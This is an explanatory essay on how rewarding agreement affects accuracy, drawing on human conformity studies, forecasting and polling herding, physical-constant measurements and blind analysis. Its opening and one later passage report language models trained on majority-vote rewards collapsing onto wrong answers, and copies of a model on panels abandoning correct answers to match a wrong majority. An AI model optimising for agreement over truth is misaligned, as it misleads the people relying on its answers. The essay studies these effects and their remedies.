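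Copies of one model differ from a scientific community in ways that make the collapse more likely. They have no private evidence, because each sees the same question and has the same training. One adjustment changes them all at once, whereas scientists change their minds separately. Scientists would also notice if every paper in their field reported the same number, and they have other reasons to object. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how far or how quickly a reward for agreement would mislead people. But the experiment does show that such a reward can improve accuracy for a long time before destroying it, without anyone intending to deceive, so early success is weak evidence that the reward is safe.

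Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. The first was to test the model on a small set of problems with known answers, as few as 1% of the collection, and stop training when its accuracy peaked. The second was to reward agreement with the majority answers of the original, untrained model, which stayed fixed during training. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The first two have rough counterparts in science. A field could occasionally test its consensus against questions whose answers become known, or compare its members' judgements with those of people who are not rewarded for agreeing with them.

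Whether the early gains appear depends on how competent the model already is, just as Condorcet's theorem requires competent members. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tried the same kind of reward on several models in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Only models specialised in mathematics improved reliably, and they did so on mathematics and science problems. One general model improved on science questions for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, and others failed from the start. One model that had failed improved under the majority reward after the researchers trained it on worked solutions that showed the reasoning.

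The effect also depends on whether the errors are alike. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) asked why rewarding the majority answer works as well as it does, even though the majority is often wrong. A training step combines adjustments from hundreds of problems. The mistaken adjustments largely cancel out if they all differ, while the correct ones add up because they have something in common.

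In one test, researchers deliberately reversed some correct grades and measured how closely the resulting adjustment to the model matched the one from true grades. On their scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and a negative number a partly opposite one. With about 20% of grades reversed at random, the match stayed at 1, within the margin of error. They then reversed the same share by a rule that applied to every problem, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The match fell to 0.29. With about 30% of grades reversed in this way, it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model away from the truth. The majority's own mistakes had an effect similar to random errors, with a match of 0.997.

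Even so, small differences added up over repeated steps. Before training, the model's most common answer was right on 75% of 500 test problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 77% if the model had trained on majority answers and 85% if it had trained on true ones. Wilson and colleagues expect the majority reward to do worst where the same misconception affects many questions. A research community that relies on one flawed instrument or statistical method is in that position, and a reward for agreement would reinforce its shared mistakes.

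A reward for agreement can also lock in a wrong answer to a single question. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time, the right one 35% and a third answer 20%. Each answer earns a reward if it matches another drawn at random, which happens 36.5% of the time on average (0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20²). Training makes the wrong answer more common because it matches 45% of the time, and makes the right answer rarer because it matches only 35% of the time, slightly below average. Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove for a simplified model in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that the answer that starts out most common almost always wins, unless something counteracts the reward.

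A bonus for rare answers, similar to the fame scientists can earn for original work, might counteract the effect of rewarding agreement. Hwang and Hwang trained a small model on 128 problems, chosen so that its most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, the model settled on a single answer to at least 66% of the problems it hadn't already settled at the start. With a large enough bonus, this fell to 2% or less. When the model tried each problem 32 times, at least one attempt was right on 71% of problems with the bonus and 56% without it. But a single attempt was right 37% of the time with the bonus and 48% without it.

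The bonus kept right answers from disappearing but made the typical answer worse. It could not turn a wrong majority into a right one, because it rewarded rare answers whether or not they were true. Hwang and Hwang argue that correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a program that checks them.

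## Experiments in which people see one another's judgements

Other experiments keep the pay the same and vary whether people can see one another's judgements. They can show how much independence people lose just by seeing those judgements, and whether the group's answer becomes less accurate as a result, but they can't measure the harm done by rewarding agreement. Scientists read one another's work whatever their employers reward, so every field probably loses some independence this way even without a reward for agreement.

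### Asch's lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student sat in a group of about eight and answered near the end, after hearing the others, who were all working for Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line. People who judged the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 students gave the majority's wrong answer 37% of the time.

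The students resisted the majority in nearly two-thirds of these rounds, although the experiment is famous as a demonstration of conformity. About a quarter of the students never followed the majority, and a few followed it almost every time.

A single opponent had little effect on the students. They gave the wrong answer 14% of the time against two opponents and 32% of the time against three, and larger majorities added little. But when one of the actors gave the right answer, students followed the majority only a quarter as often. Even when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's, the students' errors fell to 9%. A scientist who objects for bad reasons may therefore still make it easier for colleagues to report what they see. A reward for agreement that silences the first dissenter may silence others too.

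Asch offered students nothing for agreeing, but some felt a pressure to agree that amounts to a reward. *Social Influence among Experts* (Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues) reports that several told him afterwards they had given answers they knew were wrong because they didn't want to spoil his results or make the others angry. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated the experiment in 1955, with some groups face to face and others anonymous. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that people conformed in both settings, but significantly less when they were anonymous. The difference gives a rough idea of how much they conformed for approval. The conformity that remained when they were anonymous probably came from treating the other answers as evidence.

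In *Culture and Conformity* (1996), Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined the results of 133 experiments of this type from 17 countries. Conformity had declined since the 1950s in the American studies, and across countries it tended to be higher in more collectivist cultures. People also conformed more when the lines were harder to judge, and less when the majority came from a group they didn't belong to. Asch's 37% is therefore a poor guide to how often a physicist or a biologist would conform. His design also can't show whether conformity makes a group's answer less accurate, because he scripted most of the group's answers himself.

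### Closer estimates and more confidence

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested whether a group's answer becomes less accurate when its members see one another's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had officially registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, gave an estimate and then revised it four times. Between rounds, the students saw nothing, the group's average or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. Students earned up to 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate close to the truth, with no reward for agreement.

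Most guesses were too low and a few were enormous. Switzerland had registered 198 murders, but the average first guess was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore summarised each group by its geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so reduces the effect of very large ones. For the murder question, the geometric mean of the first guesses was 174.

When students saw one another's estimates, their guesses moved much closer together, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. The students did become more confident than those who revised their guesses alone. The true value also tended to shift from the middle of the group's estimates towards the edge. A government that consulted such a group would get confident advice from people who closely agreed, but the right figure might lie outside the whole range of their estimates.

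A short piece of algebra, which Lorenz and colleagues call the diversity prediction theorem, helps to interpret this. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of the estimates.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 90 and 110. Their average is 90, so its squared error is 100. The members' squared errors average 367, and the variance of the guesses is 267. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 80, 90 and 100. The members' squared errors now average 167 and the variance is 67, but the squared error of the group's average is still 100. If they move halfway again, to 85, 90 and 95, all three guesses are below the truth.

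So if a group's estimates draw together and its average gets no better, its members must on average have become more accurate. Becker reports that Farrell's 2011 reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. The groups' error also fell slightly, as Lorenz and colleagues mention in a footnote. They explain that the averages they showed students were usually too high and so pulled low guesses up towards the truth. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that seeing others' estimates makes a group less accurate, and better evidence that agreement and confidence can grow a great deal while accuracy hardly changes, even when nobody gains by agreeing.

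### Groups that improved

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, challenged the idea that groups need independent members to be accurate. They asked people to make simple estimates, such as the number of gumballs in a jar, and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the decentralised network, everyone was linked to the same number of others. In the centralised network, one person had far more links than the rest. In the control group, people revised their answers alone.

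Groups in decentralised networks became more accurate, although their members' opinions also became more alike. Groups in centralised networks were as likely to get worse as to improve, because the result depended on whether the central person was right.

Becker explains the improvement with a model in which each person's new estimate is

α × (her own estimate) + (1 − α) × (the average of her neighbours' estimates),

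where α measures how firmly she holds on to her own view. If everyone is equally connected and α is unrelated to accuracy, the group gradually converges on the average of its first estimates. That average doesn't change, so the group gains only if accurate people tend to hold on more firmly.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people who can see one another's guesses say 100, 80 and 60, for an average of 80. The first is sure of her answer and keeps it (α = 1), while the others each give half the weight to their own guess and half to the average of the other two. After one round the estimates are 100, 80 and 75, and the average has risen to 85. If the person who guessed 60 is the stubborn one instead, the average falls to 75. Becker cites earlier findings that confidence tends to go with accuracy, which would make the first case more common.

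The group's median can improve even if stubbornness has nothing to do with accuracy. When a few guesses are very high, the average lies above the median, so if the median is too low, people raise it by moving towards the average. This helps only if they don't overshoot. On the Zurich question about murders, the median first guess was 170 and the average 838, so full convergence on the average would have moved the median much further from the true figure of 198.

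### What decides between the two results

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. But centralisation alone can't explain why the Zurich groups failed to improve significantly, because all their members saw the same information and nobody had a special position. Becker argues that the experiment, which had only 24 group answers in each condition, was too small to detect the improvement.

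The group's first estimates also matter. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes a simple model in which influence can help or harm, depending on how accurate and varied the group is initially. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested a related idea on data from four experiments, with 2,885 people in 99 groups. Groups did better with evenly spread influence when their first estimates looked like a bell curve, and with concentrated influence when the estimates had a long tail of very high guesses.

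Giving one person extra influence can make a group's answer more accurate even if she is no wiser than the others. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 100 and one guesses 1,100, so the average is 200. One person, chosen at random, then gets a third of the total influence, and the rest is shared equally among all ten, including her. There is a nine in ten chance that she guessed 100, in which case the group's answer falls to 167, but if she guessed 1,100 it rises to 500.

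Concentrated influence therefore brings this group closer to the truth nine times in ten, but it doubles the average squared error because the error in the tenth case is so large. In their theory, Almaatouq and colleagues measure success by how often the group gets closer, and they point out that other measures can favour a different arrangement. A field that can survive many small errors but not one large one might still prefer to spread influence evenly.

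Whether seeing others' judgements helps a group thus depends on who has influence, whether the people who hold firm are the accurate ones, and how the first estimates are distributed around the truth. A reward for agreement could change who holds firm, because it gives people who know the answer a reason to give way.

### Hiding forecasts on Estimize

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where users, including professional analysts and students, predict companies' quarterly earnings per share. Users earn points when their forecasts are more accurate than Wall Street's consensus and lose points when they are less accurate, so the site does not reward agreement. Before making a forecast, a user could open a page that showed the other users' forecasts and their average.

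In 38,115 forecasts from 2012 to 2015, users who had opened the page showing other users' forecasts relied less on their own information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the average forecast was less accurate when more users had looked. However, users chose whether to look, and those with little information of their own may have looked more often.

Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, they hid the other Estimize forecasts from randomly chosen users but left Wall Street's consensus visible. They paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by another user who could see everything. Individual blind forecasts were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a cent per share, but their average was closer to the company's actual earnings than the average of the paired forecasts in 62 of 103 cases.

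A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the early forecasts average 10 cents too high, and each later user's own information has an independent error of typically 20 cents. The table compares users who rely only on their own information with those who give half the weight to the early average. Errors are root-mean-square, in cents.

| Later users | One forecast | Average of 16 | Average of 100 |
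|---|---|---|---|
| Use only their own information | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Give half the weight to the early average | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Looking at the early average nearly halves each user's error. But it also gives everyone the same error of 5 cents, which averaging can't remove.

There is good but not overwhelming evidence that averages are more accurate when people make their judgements without seeing one another's. These blind averages beat the sighted ones in 62 of 103 comparisons. If the two were equally accurate, the blind averages would win at least that many by luck about one time in 40. Da and Huang report a probability below one in 10,000, which the count alone does not support.

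Their second comparison came from a pilot with 13 companies, in which users made blind forecasts and could then revise them immediately. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Some of the differences were tiny, such as about a hundredth of a cent per share for Apple.

In November 2015 Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from each user until that user had made one. For the same companies, its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time in the year after the change. The site may also have improved for other reasons, but Da and Huang found that a larger number of forecasts did not explain the gain.

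Influence on Estimize was also uneven. The users whose forecasts others viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, but later users tended to follow them, so their early mistakes remained in the final consensus. They were in something like the central position of a centralised network, but were not accurate enough for that to be useful. Estimize users compete for points and small prizes, so the career worries that can affect Wall Street analysts probably explain little of this.

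### People look too soon

People would not need the Estimize rule if they knew when to form their own opinion first. *Information choice in a social learning experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they know this, using a version of the urn game in which each player could see either a private clue or the earlier players' guesses, but not both.

If the first two players each followed their own clue, their two guesses together are only as useful to the third player as one clue of her own. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time. Both guesses are then right 49% of the time. They disagree 42% of the time, which leaves her to toss a coin, so by relying on them she is right 49% + 21% = 70% of the time. If earlier players sometimes make mistakes, her own clue is more useful than their two guesses.

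In theory, players should choose to see others' guesses rather than a private clue from the fourth position on, but most of Duffy and colleagues' subjects did so from the third. Because people sometimes guessed against the information they had chosen, a private clue would have been the better choice in every position. In the earlier urn games, people trusted their own clues too much, but they received both kinds of information automatically. People may therefore rely too much on their own evidence once they have it, yet collect it too rarely. A scientist who has to choose between reading colleagues' conclusions and running her own test is in a situation more like the newer game.

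### Grant reviewers shown other scores

Experienced scientists might be less easily swayed than students. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this in a real competition for small research grants, with 277 reviewers from seven American medical schools. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 8. Most then saw a range of scores, supposedly from other reviewers, that was entirely above or below their own score. The experimenters had invented these ranges, and only the reviewers' original scores counted towards the awards.

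Reviewers changed their score in 47% of the reviews in which they saw invented scores. In the 30 control reviews, where they could revise their score but saw no others, nobody changed it. Almost all the changes were towards the invented scores, and most were by a single point. Reviewers were anonymous and gained nothing by agreeing, so they were probably using the other scores as evidence. This was sensible, because Teplitskiy and colleagues note that under a standard statistical model, reviewers should nearly always have adjusted their scores a little.

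Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most-cited tenth of reviewers did so about 24 points less often than the rest. If reviewers could see one another's real scores, the most-cited scientists would have more influence on the result because they change their scores less often. That would help if they were better judges, as in Becker's model, but there was little sign that they were. Their original scores were no closer than other reviewers' to the average score for the same proposal, although this is a poor test of judgement because it counts agreement as quality.

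Reviewers also lowered very high scores more often than they raised very low ones (64% of the time against 24%). Suppose a risky proposal gets an 8 and a 2, while a safe one gets two 5s, so both average 5. If each extreme score moves one point towards the middle at those rates, the risky proposal's average falls to 4.8 and the safe one's stays at 5. That difference could lose the risky proposal its funding when money is short. *Conservatism Gets Funded* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar bias in two grant competitions with 369 evaluators, who lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

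These experiments show that expert reviewers judge less independently when they see other reviewers' scores, and that this may put unusual ideas at a disadvantage. The experiments can't show that the final decisions were worse, because nobody knows which proposals deserved the money.

### Unanimity before and after discussion

Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, tested how discussion changes the link between agreement and accuracy. They gave questions from the American medical licensing examination to panels of three copies of a language model. The copies voted separately, read a summary of all three analyses and voted again. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but many more panels became unanimous. When a panel ended up unanimous, its answer was right 81–94% of the time if the first votes had also been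 unanimous, but only 58–63% of the time if they had split two to one. A lone dissenter who had the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one in 59–72% of cases, almost as often as dissenters who were wrong gave way. If one question a panel got right and one it got wrong were picked at random, the panel had agreed more closely on the right one about 68% of the time before the discussion and 54–57% afterwards, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. Panels of three different models, tested on Vietnamese questions, showed a similar decline. In a simulation where only mistaken dissenters gave way, the panels became just as unanimous, but their agreement remained nearly as good a sign of a right answer as it had been before the discussion.

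## Published forecasts and measurements that sit too close together

Researchers can't rerun a real profession with its members kept apart, but they can check whether its published figures are more alike than chance would explain. They can use a poll's sample size or a measurement's stated error to calculate how much honest, independent figures should differ. Under-dispersion means that the published figures differ by less than this.

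### How close is too close

Suppose ten pollsters each question 1,000 randomly chosen voters in an evenly divided two-candidate race. A candidate's share in one poll will typically be off by 1.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5/1,000). The lead will be off by twice as much, because every point one candidate gains is a point the other loses. The ten reported leads should therefore have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

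If ten polls have a standard deviation of only 1 point, their variance is 1, compared with an expected variance of 10. The test multiplies the ratio of observed to expected variance by nine, one less than the number of polls, which gives 9 × 1/10, or 0.9. For honest polls, this figure follows a chi-squared distribution with an average of 9, and is 0.9 or less about once in 2,700 times.

That calculation assumes simple random samples, which pollsters rarely have. Many weight their samples so that each party's past voters appear in the right proportion. If 90% of past voters still support the same party, this weighting removes most of the random variation, and the expected standard deviation falls from 3.2 points to 1.9. A spread of 1 point would then occur about one time in 50, which is unusual but no longer damning.

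Figures can also cluster because several teams used the same data, because people sensibly treated earlier results as evidence, or because researchers checked selectively, looking harder for mistakes when a result surprised them. All of this can happen without a reward for agreement. But a pollster who feared standing out would also adjust the weights or shelve an odd result, so the spread of the figures isn't enough to identify the motive. Evidence about what happens to people who disagree is more useful, and it exists for one profession.

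### Security analysts

Security analysts forecast companies' earnings, and everyone can see within months how accurate they were, so an employer who wanted only accuracy could simply reward it. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them for bold forecasts, far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. In a working paper of the same name, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998) reported that older analysts strayed further from the consensus, forecast earlier and revised less often. The theory of reputational herding predicts this pattern if people with short records have the most to lose.

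An employer might defend the penalty by arguing that a few quarters of forecasts are a noisy measure of skill, and that an analyst with an average record and many bold forecasts may have been lucky. Whatever the employer's reason, a young analyst who doubts the consensus has something to gain by staying close to it.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, counted a forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both. Bold forecasts were more accurate than the rest. Analysts made them more often if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger broker, and less often if they followed many industries. Analysts probably depart from the consensus when they have good information, so a cautious analyst wouldn't necessarily improve by being bolder. But the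 results suggest that the consensus misses useful information when inexperienced analysts keep it to themselves.

However, *Who Herds?* (Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati, 2006) found that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus, as in the forecasting contests described earlier. Its test does not depend on the spread of forecasts. If analysts shade their forecasts towards the consensus, actual earnings should usually be higher than any forecast that is above the consensus. The study found that earnings were usually lower than such forecasts. *Local versus foreign analysts forecast accuracy* (2021) cites three studies in which herding was associated with better forecasts.

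Brokers reward optimism as well as agreement. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to move to better jobs. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had helped to sell, their careers depended more on optimism and less on accuracy.

The job losses are good evidence that disagreeing harms some analysts' careers, but weaker evidence that this makes the consensus less accurate. The Estimize experiment is better evidence on that second question.

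### Pollsters

The final polls before the British election of May 2015 put the Conservatives and Labour level on 34% on average, but the Conservatives won by 38% to 31%. The polling industry's own associations commissioned an inquiry. *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* (Sturgis, Baker and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the main cause of the error was unrepresentative samples. The pollsters had reached too many Labour supporters, and their weighting did not correct for it.

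The inquiry also looked for herding, because all nine members of the British Polling Council had put the gap between the parties at zero or one point. After adjusting for sample size, the variance of the reported lead halved between the early campaign and the day before the vote. With so few polls, however, a fall that large could easily have happened by chance (p = 0.27).

Five of the nine pollsters had changed their methods during the campaign. Sturgis and colleagues had the raw data, so they recalculated the final polls with the earlier methods. The spread grew by less than 10%. It would have had to double for the changes to explain the convergence, and the changes had made the polls slightly more accurate. Sturgis and colleagues also applied one common weighting scheme to every poll, and the results then ranged from a four-point Labour lead to a two-point Conservative one. The pollsters'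 own choices had therefore pulled the results together, although most of those choices dated from before the campaign and may have suited each firm's sample.

Moving polls towards a tie can make their average wrong, whereas moving them towards the average of other polls cannot do so by itself. Sturgis and colleagues note that moving towards a tie appeals to pollsters because it makes them less likely to name the wrong winner. They found no sign of collusion, thought each firm had probably been trying to be accurate, and concluded only that herding may have contributed.

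Australia's election polls failed in a similar way in 2019. They report a two-party vote, which reassigns the votes of smaller parties according to voters' second choices. The final polls all had Labor ahead with 51% to 52%, but the Coalition won with 51.5%. The astronomer Brian Schmidt calculated odds of more than 100,000 to 1 against 16 polls from the campaign agreeing so closely by chance.

The chair of the Australian inquiry summarised its findings in The Conversation's *How can Australia reduce the risk of another systemic polling failure*. The samples almost certainly contained too many graduates and probably too many people interested in politics. Both groups lean towards Labor. The inquiry received only limited cooperation from the pollsters and could not rule out herding. Goot's *The polls* recounts that one pollster admitted withholding his figures because they disagreed with everyone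 else's, and that he never disclosed them. This is the clearest case of suppression on record, but it involves only one pollster.

Forecasts that sit too close together can still be right. Armarium Interreta (2021), a blog that modelled the Australian polls, points out that they were also suspiciously close to one another in 2016, when they were right. After 2019 the industry became more open and its methods more varied, according to Bonham (2022), in *Federal Election 2022*, and the failure did not recur in 2022.

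In 2025 the polls again shared an error. Ten final polls gave Labor between 51% and 53% of the two-party vote, but Labor won 55.2%. Random samples of the sizes that Goot lists would produce a spread that narrow about one time in 15, so the clustering is only mildly suspicious. Chance cannot explain the shared error, though. The ten polls questioned about 21,500 people in total, so chance alone should have left their average off by about a third of a point, but it was off by 2.9 points. Goot considers herding, but thinks it more likely that the pollsters shared a belief that Labor could not win by much while living costs were rising.

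Just before the 2024 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver counted 249 polls in the seven most contested states. In 193 of them (78%), the candidates were within 2.5 points of each other. Even if every state had been tied, sampling error should have left only about 55% of the polls that close. Silver put the odds against so many close polls at 9.5 trillion to 1.

Those odds also assume something like simple random sampling, but many American pollsters had begun to weight by how people said they had voted in 2020. If all had done so, and 90% of voters had stayed loyal, about 79% of polls in tied states would have come within 2.5 points. Not every pollster did, and the states were not tied, since Donald Trump won them by 0.9 to 5.5 points. Weighting therefore probably explains much of the clustering, but not all of it. A pollster may also have chosen this weighting partly because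 it gave the expected answer.

In all three countries, unrepresentative samples and shared ways of adjusting them explain the polling errors better than a reward for agreement does. Pollsters have a reason to avoid being wrong alone, and some have probably acted on it. But everyone can compare their polls with the election result, and a firm that is right when the others are wrong can expect new clients.

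### The charge of the electron

Physicists often wait much longer for a test like that. The best-known story about measurements staying too close to a famous earlier one comes from a 1974 speech by Richard Feynman. In the 1910s Robert Millikan had measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops in an electric field. His result was slightly too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later value was a little higher than the last because physicists looked for a mistake when their value was far above Millikan's and looked less hard when it was close.

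The published measurements don't show this slow climb. Millikan's 1917 value for the electron's charge, in the units of the time, was 4.774, with a stated error of 0.005. The modern value is 4.803. The first serious challenge to Millikan's value came from a different method. Physicists measured the wavelength of X-rays with a finely ruled grating, then used those X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal. From that spacing they calculated how many atoms a given amount of matter contains. The total charge carried by that many atoms was already known, so they divided it by the number of atoms to get the charge of one electron. Erik Bäcklin used this method in 1928 and obtained 4.793, about two-thirds of the way from Millikan's value to the modern one. Joyce Bearden obtained 4.806 in 1931, slightly above the modern value.

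The accepted value lagged. In 1929 Raymond Birge, who compiled the standard tables of physical constants, recommended 4.770, which rested on Millikan's data. For several years physicists suspected a fault in the gratings or the crystals. Others then remeasured the viscosity of air, which raised the oil-drop result as well, and by 1941 Birge was recommending 4.8025.

Feynman was therefore partly right. Physicists did question the new method before the old one, but that was reasonable while the old one had the better record. Nobody knows how many high values went unpublished. Schaefer (2007), in *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance*, retells the story with a different motive, saying that nobody wanted to disagree with a Nobel prize winner. If so, physicists were rewarded for agreeing, but Feynman's own version requires only that they checked some results more carefully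 than others.

Selective checking can bias the published average even when every correction is right and nobody is trying to agree. Suppose the true value is 103 and the accepted value is 100. Half of all experiments contain a mistake that raises the result by 3, and the other half contain one that lowers it by 3. A careful search would find either mistake. The physicists who get 106 are surprised, so they search, find the mistake and publish 103. Those who get 100 see nothing wrong and publish it. The published average is 101.5, but it would have been 103 if nobody had checked anything.

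In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical measurements and recommended values with later, better ones. They found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In one of their examples, four measurements of the speed of light between 1928 and 1941 gave values between 299,768 and 299,778 kilometres per second, with stated errors of 10 to 14. The four values were closer to one another than to the correct figure, 299,792.

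Three of the four measurements used the same kind of electrical shutter to chop the light into pulses, and a fault common to these shutters may explain part of the error. The fourth used a rotating mirror. Its agreement with the others could be a coincidence, or the experimenters could have stopped looking for mistakes when they reached the expected figure. Whatever the cause, the stated errors were too small, so physicists who believed them had good reason to distrust a higher result.

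### The distance to a neighbouring galaxy

Astronomers have argued in more detail about their own case, the measured distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near ours. This distance helps to calibrate the distances of galaxies further away. Astronomers state it on a logarithmic scale, on which 18.50 is about 160,000 light years and a change of 0.1 changes the distance by about 5%. Before 2001, published values ranged from about 18.1 to 18.8, a much wider range than their stated errors could explain. In 2001 a large project using the Hubble Space Telescope adopted 18.50, with an error of 0.10, and the scatter soon disappeared.

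Schaefer collected 31 measurements dated after 2002. If the true value was 18.50 and the stated errors were right, 38% of the measurements should have fallen within half their stated error of that value, but 68% did. A test that compares the whole set of deviations with the expected bell curve gave a probability of 0.0023. A chi-squared test gave a less striking result because a few outliers widened the overall spread.

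Schaefer doubted that astronomers had suddenly begun to overstate their errors, since they take pride in small ones. He also found substantial overlap in data in only two of the 31 papers. That left what he called the band-wagon effect. An astronomer can choose among many reasonable inputs and corrections, and may stop when the answer looks right. One who gets an unusual answer may delay the paper to look for mistakes, and referees may examine it more harshly. Harsher refereeing rewards agreement, but the other behaviors could be sincere attempts to avoid mistakes.

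Schaefer also compared the Large Magellanic Cloud with the Small Magellanic Cloud, a neighbouring galaxy that astronomers measure in the same ways but that the Hubble project had not covered. The typical gap between a measurement and the accepted value fell from 1.24 to 0.43 times the stated error for the large galaxy, but rose from 1.0 to 1.2 times for the small one. Better methods should have affected both. However, Schaefer had only five measurements of the small galaxy from after 2002, too few to be strong evidence.

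de Grijs, Wicker and Bono (2014), in *Clustering of Local Group distances*, reached a different conclusion from 233 distances published between 1990 and 2013. Many of the clustered values used Cepheids, stars whose regular pulsation reveals their true brightness. Of 37 such values published between 2001 and 2009, at least 22 relied on the same survey of stars, which became public in 1999. Many also took their calibration from the same satellite. Values based on other kinds of star had similar overlaps. Schaefer had dismissed these sources because they appeared too early to explain a change around 2002, but de Grijs and colleagues argue that a delay of 18 months to two years before the first papers is normal.

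The disagreement is partly about what counts as independent. Schaefer stressed that the papers calibrated their stars in different ways, while de Grijs and colleagues stressed that so many of them took their stars from the same place. Sharing on that scale could make the values cluster too tightly. If three-quarters of the variance in each measurement's error comes from a source common to all of them, the values will scatter only half as widely as their error bars suggest, which is about what Schaefer found. But a shared error should also have moved the whole cluster away from 18.50, unless the Hubble project had the same error or the error happened to be small.

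In 2013 astronomers measured the distance geometrically, using pairs of stars that pass in front of each other, and obtained 18.493. The consensus had been right, so whatever caused the clustering did little damage to the field's answer, but it did make that answer look more certain than it was. By 2004 one review was quoting an error of 0.02, while Schaefer thought 0.10 was more realistic.

Shared data is probably the main explanation. De Grijs and colleagues do not rule out some publication bias after 2001, and they see a clear case of it before then, when published values clustered near 18.3 and 18.6. Neither side has direct evidence of why any astronomer chose a particular input or withheld a result.

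### Dark energy and the Hubble constant

Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, examined 637 measurements of 12 quantities that describe the universe, published between 1990 and 2010. Before 2000, the stated errors were too small by a factor of about two. Later measurements were generally as accurate as claimed, but those of the density of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, seemed too close to the result from WMAP, a satellite that mapped the oldest light in the universe. Of 28 values published since 2003, only two differed from that result by more than their stated error, when about nine should have.

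If the values were independent, so few outliers would arise about once in 450 times. But with 12 quantities, the chance that at least one would look this odd is about 1 in 40. Cosmologists also often combine new observations with WMAP data, which would legitimately draw their results towards WMAP's. Croft and Dailey say only that confirmation bias may be affecting these measurements. They read only abstracts, and *Median statistics cosmological parameter values* (2013) reports their own estimate that this missed about 40% of the available measurements.

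Measurements of the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, show the opposite pattern. In *A Chi-Squared Analysis of the Measurements of Two Cosmological Parameters Over Time*, Faerber and López-Corredoira (2020) found that 163 values published between 1976 and 2019 were spread far more widely than their stated errors allow. The chi-squared figures were between 480 and 576, but would have been about 160 if the stated errors were accurate. They concluded that at least a fifth of the measurements had understated errors.

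Scientists may be conforming even when their published values are widely scattered. Schaefer recalls that rival groups of astronomers each kept reporting values close to their own favourite. If two camps each herd around a different number, the values within each camp will be too close together while those of the whole field are too spread out, so a test on all the values together would miss the herding. The test can also fail when people understate their errors. If true errors are twice the stated ones and conformity halves the scatter, the published values will scatter as much as the stated errors predict.

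### Hiding the answer during the analysis

Blind analysis hides a result from physicists until they have finished analysing the data, so they cannot steer it towards the accepted value. In one version, a computer adds a secret number to the measurement before anyone sees it. The team then chooses which data to keep, looks for mistakes and estimates the errors while seeing only the shifted answer. When everyone agrees that the analysis is finished, the team removes the secret number and commits to publishing whatever result appears.

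Frank Dunnington did something similar in the 1930s when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle inside the apparatus. He asked his instrument maker to set the angle at roughly 340 degrees and did not measure it exactly until he had finished the rest of the analysis.

In the example of selective checking, a secret shift would stop the physicists from knowing which results were surprising. They would have to check every experiment equally hard, and they would all publish 103. Blinding also works against a reward for agreement, because physicists who want to please a referee don't know which choices would do so. Since it counters both motives, blinding can't show which one had influenced the physicists.

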